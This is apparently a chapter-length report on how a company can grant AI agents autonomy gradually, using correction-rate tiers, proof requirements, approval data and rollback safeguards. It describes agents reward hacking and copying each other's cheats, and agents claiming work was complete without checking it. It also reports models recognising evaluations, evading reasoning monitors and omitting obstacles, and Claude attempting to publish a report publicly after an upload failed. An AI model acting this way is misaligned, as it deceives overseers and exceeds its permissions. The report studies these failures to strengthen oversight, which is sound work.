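The company can make better use of a short record if it judges each skill separately. An agent may be good at finding missing purchase orders long before anyone should let it pay suppliers. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for this, with four tiers for each skill:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
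| Observe only | Study how people do the work, with no output | Guide what it infers |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no outside effect | Review every draft |
| Draft | Prepare outputs for real use | Approve each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill under continuous monitoring | Step in when something unusual happens |

To leave the first tier, a skill only needs a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions work as follows:

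1. The system divides the skill's outputs into consecutive windows of equal size. The correction rate of a window is the number of outputs that a person corrected divided by the number in the window.
2. The rate in the latest window must be lower than the rate three windows earlier.
3. It must also be no higher than a fixed limit.
4. If the company has a validated automatic score for quality, a set share of the outputs must reach a pass mark.
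5. A person must authorise the promotion, and the system records the authorisation.

The system demotes a skill automatically if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar. The skill then has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Weber and Taneja don't specify the window size or the limits. Suppose the company uses windows of 50 letters to suppliers and a limit of 4 percent. If clerks correct 9, 6, 4 and then 2 letters in successive windows, the correction rate falls from 18 to 4 percent, and the skill qualifies after 200 letters if a manager agrees.

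An agent can meet these conditions by luck. If its letters need correcting 10 percent of the time, it has about a one-in-ten chance of meeting both limits in any one window, and it gets another chance every 50 letters. The requirement to improve would also block an agent that never needed a correction, because it could not improve on its earlier rate. The company could use larger windows and drop this requirement for skills whose correction rate is already well below the limit.

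A low correction rate may also mean that the clerks have stopped reading carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to see whether the clerks catch them. In the autonomous tier, the correction rate has to come from a random sample. If clerks check 5 percent of the letters, the agent has to send 1,000 before they have checked 50.

The promotion rule is a proposal. Weber and Taneja, who work at the start-up Pheo, ran a pilot but did not test whether the rule picks out skills that are ready. Each test used 40 to 60 prompts, and one AI model scored another's answers. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topics changed, and recovered when the system switched to a different way of producing answers.

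Judging skills separately can also miss the danger of combining two harmless ones. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, warns that individually acceptable actions can add up to something nobody authorised. For example, an agent that may read contracts and email suppliers could send one supplier another's prices. Tallam would make permissions depend on what the agent has already done, so that reading a confidential file can block outside messages for the rest of the session.

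### Corrections or proof?

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, would base an agent's promotion to more independence on proof that someone or something checked its work. The two Intel engineers analysed 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent. They estimate that the agent handed back 23.4 percent of its code changes without a check after the last edit (95 percent interval 17.1 to 35.7). Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8 percent) had no check between the edit and the claim.

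The true gap could be smaller, because the developer may have tested some of the work outside the agent. It could also be larger, because the analysis counted a check as proof even if the check failed. Khan and Kumar K S propose these levels, which an agent earns separately for each class of task:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Propose code that a person applies | None |
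| Assisted edit | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits really succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| Verified edit | Edit without approval of each step | Proof or a warning for every claim, few unchecked changes and no leaked passwords |
| Multi-agent autonomy | Run other agents that build on each other's work | A trace of every hand-off, and proof for at least 95 percent of completion claims |
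| Unattended delivery | Put code into service | Independent tests of the results, a log that can be replayed, and automatic demotion |

The agent in the study had proof for only 42 percent of its completion claims, so it was far from the fourth level. Any agent would automatically lose its level if a measure crossed its limit, such as after a model update.

Requiring proof that an agent's work is correct depends less on an attentive reviewer than tracking its correction rate does. But this suits code better than letters, because there is no test to run on a letter. The invoice company could require proof where a check exists, such as matching the total to the purchase order, and count reviewers' corrections elsewhere.

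International guidance that followed a May 2026 meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore also recommends extending agents' autonomy gradually. Its principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Organisations can relax these approvals as an agent demonstrates its reliability. The principle sets no thresholds, so a company could follow it with either of these gates or a much weaker one.

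### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also looked at how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

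Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17 percent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who disliked the agent may also have given up long before 750 sessions, so the trend may partly reflect which users stayed.

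Newer data give less reason to rely on users to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

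Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6 percent.

The study supported a product decision, since Anthropic was making the automated check the default. Testers may also care less about a practice environment than about their own code, but even if people are twice as careful with their own work, they would still miss most dangerous commands. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found less unintended serious harm with the check, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

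Careful developers also approve actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way. Autonomy varied far more between developers than between activities, which is a good reason for a company to set it by task instead of leaving it to each user.

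Asking for approval of every action is therefore a poor safeguard, and a record of approvals is weak evidence of safety. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, then after 1,000 approvals without a refusal, the share of dangerous commands could still be as high as 2.2 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for a perfect reviewer. The prototype in *Hedwig* (2026) learns when to ask from its user's past approvals, but an agent that does this could also learn from careless approvals.

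It makes more sense to let an automated check handle routine actions and to ask people about plans and irreversible steps. The company can then occasionally test its reviewers with a harmless prompt that looks dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Its system also returns to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This brings in a person when the agent keeps attempting risky actions, but the experiment suggests that the person will need more help than another prompt provides.

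### Does a supervised record predict unsupervised conduct?

An agent's ordinary mistakes under supervision often predict the ones it will make without supervision. An agent that misreads a faded invoice will probably misread it whether or not a clerk is watching. But an agent can also break a rule to finish a task, and whether it does may depend on whether its surroundings look like a test.

The news site Transformer reports that references to being evaluated were much more frequent in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in an earlier model's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI similarly cautioned in the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

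Its successor showed more signs of recognising evaluations, according to the November system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The model's behaviour may have improved, or it may have recognised more of the simulations, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

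A clean record can be much less informative if the agent recognises when it is supervised. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it recognises supervision, and recognises it in a share *a* of its supervised tasks. Only the other tasks show how it behaves unwatched, so the upper limit on its rate of unsupervised rule-breaking after *n* clean tasks rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* × (1 − *a*)). With 3,000 tasks and *a* at 90 percent, the limit rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If the agent always recognises supervision, the record contains no information about unsupervised rule-breaking. Nobody can measure *a* reliably, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since recognising a test need not change what a model does.

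To test whether the agent behaves as well without approval as with it, the company could choose half of its reversible tasks at random, remove the approval step from them, and have someone audit both halves afterwards without knowing which tasks had required approval. If the agent breaks more rules on the tasks without approval, its supervised record is a poor guide to how it will behave with more independence. The auditors should work from logs that the agent can't edit, because its own account of a task is not enough. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

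### When agents copy each other

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent's misconduct can spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated this way, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone.

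If each agent in a team of ten independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating before it sees anyone else's work, about half of such teams will contain at least one agent that cheats. If the system accepts one agent's cheating and the others see it, Vaid's result suggests that eight or nine of the other nine will copy it, which a test of single agents would not reveal.

Catching one agent's cheat doesn't stop others from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

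The results depend heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

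Because cheating spreads within a team of agents, a company should count team efforts instead of tasks when it estimates the cheating rate. If ten agents complete 300 tasks without cheating and each team effort covers ten tasks, the company has 30 clean results, and the upper limit on the rate is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The company should test the agents as a team and let them see each other's graded work, including a planted example of cheating. It has reason to repeat the test if it changes the agents' instructions or what they can see of each other's work.

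### Undoing what an agent did

Since neither approvals nor a clean record can guarantee good conduct, the company also needs to limit the damage. Software offers some fallbacks that a vehicle doesn't have:

| Fallback | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent works on an isolated copy | The task needs live data or outside services |
| Staging | Changes wait as drafts until a separate step releases them | Somebody releases them without checking |
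| Spending limit | The payment system refuses anything above a cap | The agent splits a payment, or the harm isn't financial |
| Reversible write | The system keeps the old value of every record | Another system acts on the wrong value first |
| Rollback | The company restores everything to an earlier state | Good work since then is lost, and emails stay sent |

Each of these takes some effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Safin and Balta suggest putting a separate staging layer in front of accounting software that has no draft state, which adds some delay.

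A spending limit is especially useful for a new agent because it works even when nobody knows the failure probability. If the agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day and a clerk checks the payments every weekday morning, it can lose at most $5,000 between checks during the week, or $15,000 from Friday to Monday. The limit has to cover the daily total, since a limit of $500 per payment would still allow 100 bad payments. It should also cover all the agents together. Ten agents with separate limits could lose $50,000 in a day, and if they copy each other, they may all fail on the same day.

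Rollback depends on finding the error in time. In Khan and Kumar K S's data, when one session reused a file from another, the typical gap was 8.8 days. If a company keeps backups for a week, more than half of such reuse would happen after it had deleted the last backup from before the error. By then, restoring the file may also mean undoing work that other agents built on it. The backups also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them.

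Restoring from a backup can't undo a leak. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked it. If the report had been published, deleting it wouldn't have removed any copies other people had already made.

For its first few weeks, the invoice company's agent could therefore search records and draft letters freely, as long as it can't send anything outside the company. It could change bookkeeping codes by itself, because a clerk can restore them, and pay small amounts to verified suppliers within the shared daily cap. A person would approve outgoing letters, larger payments and record deletions. If the agent does well, the company should first give it more independence on reversible tasks.
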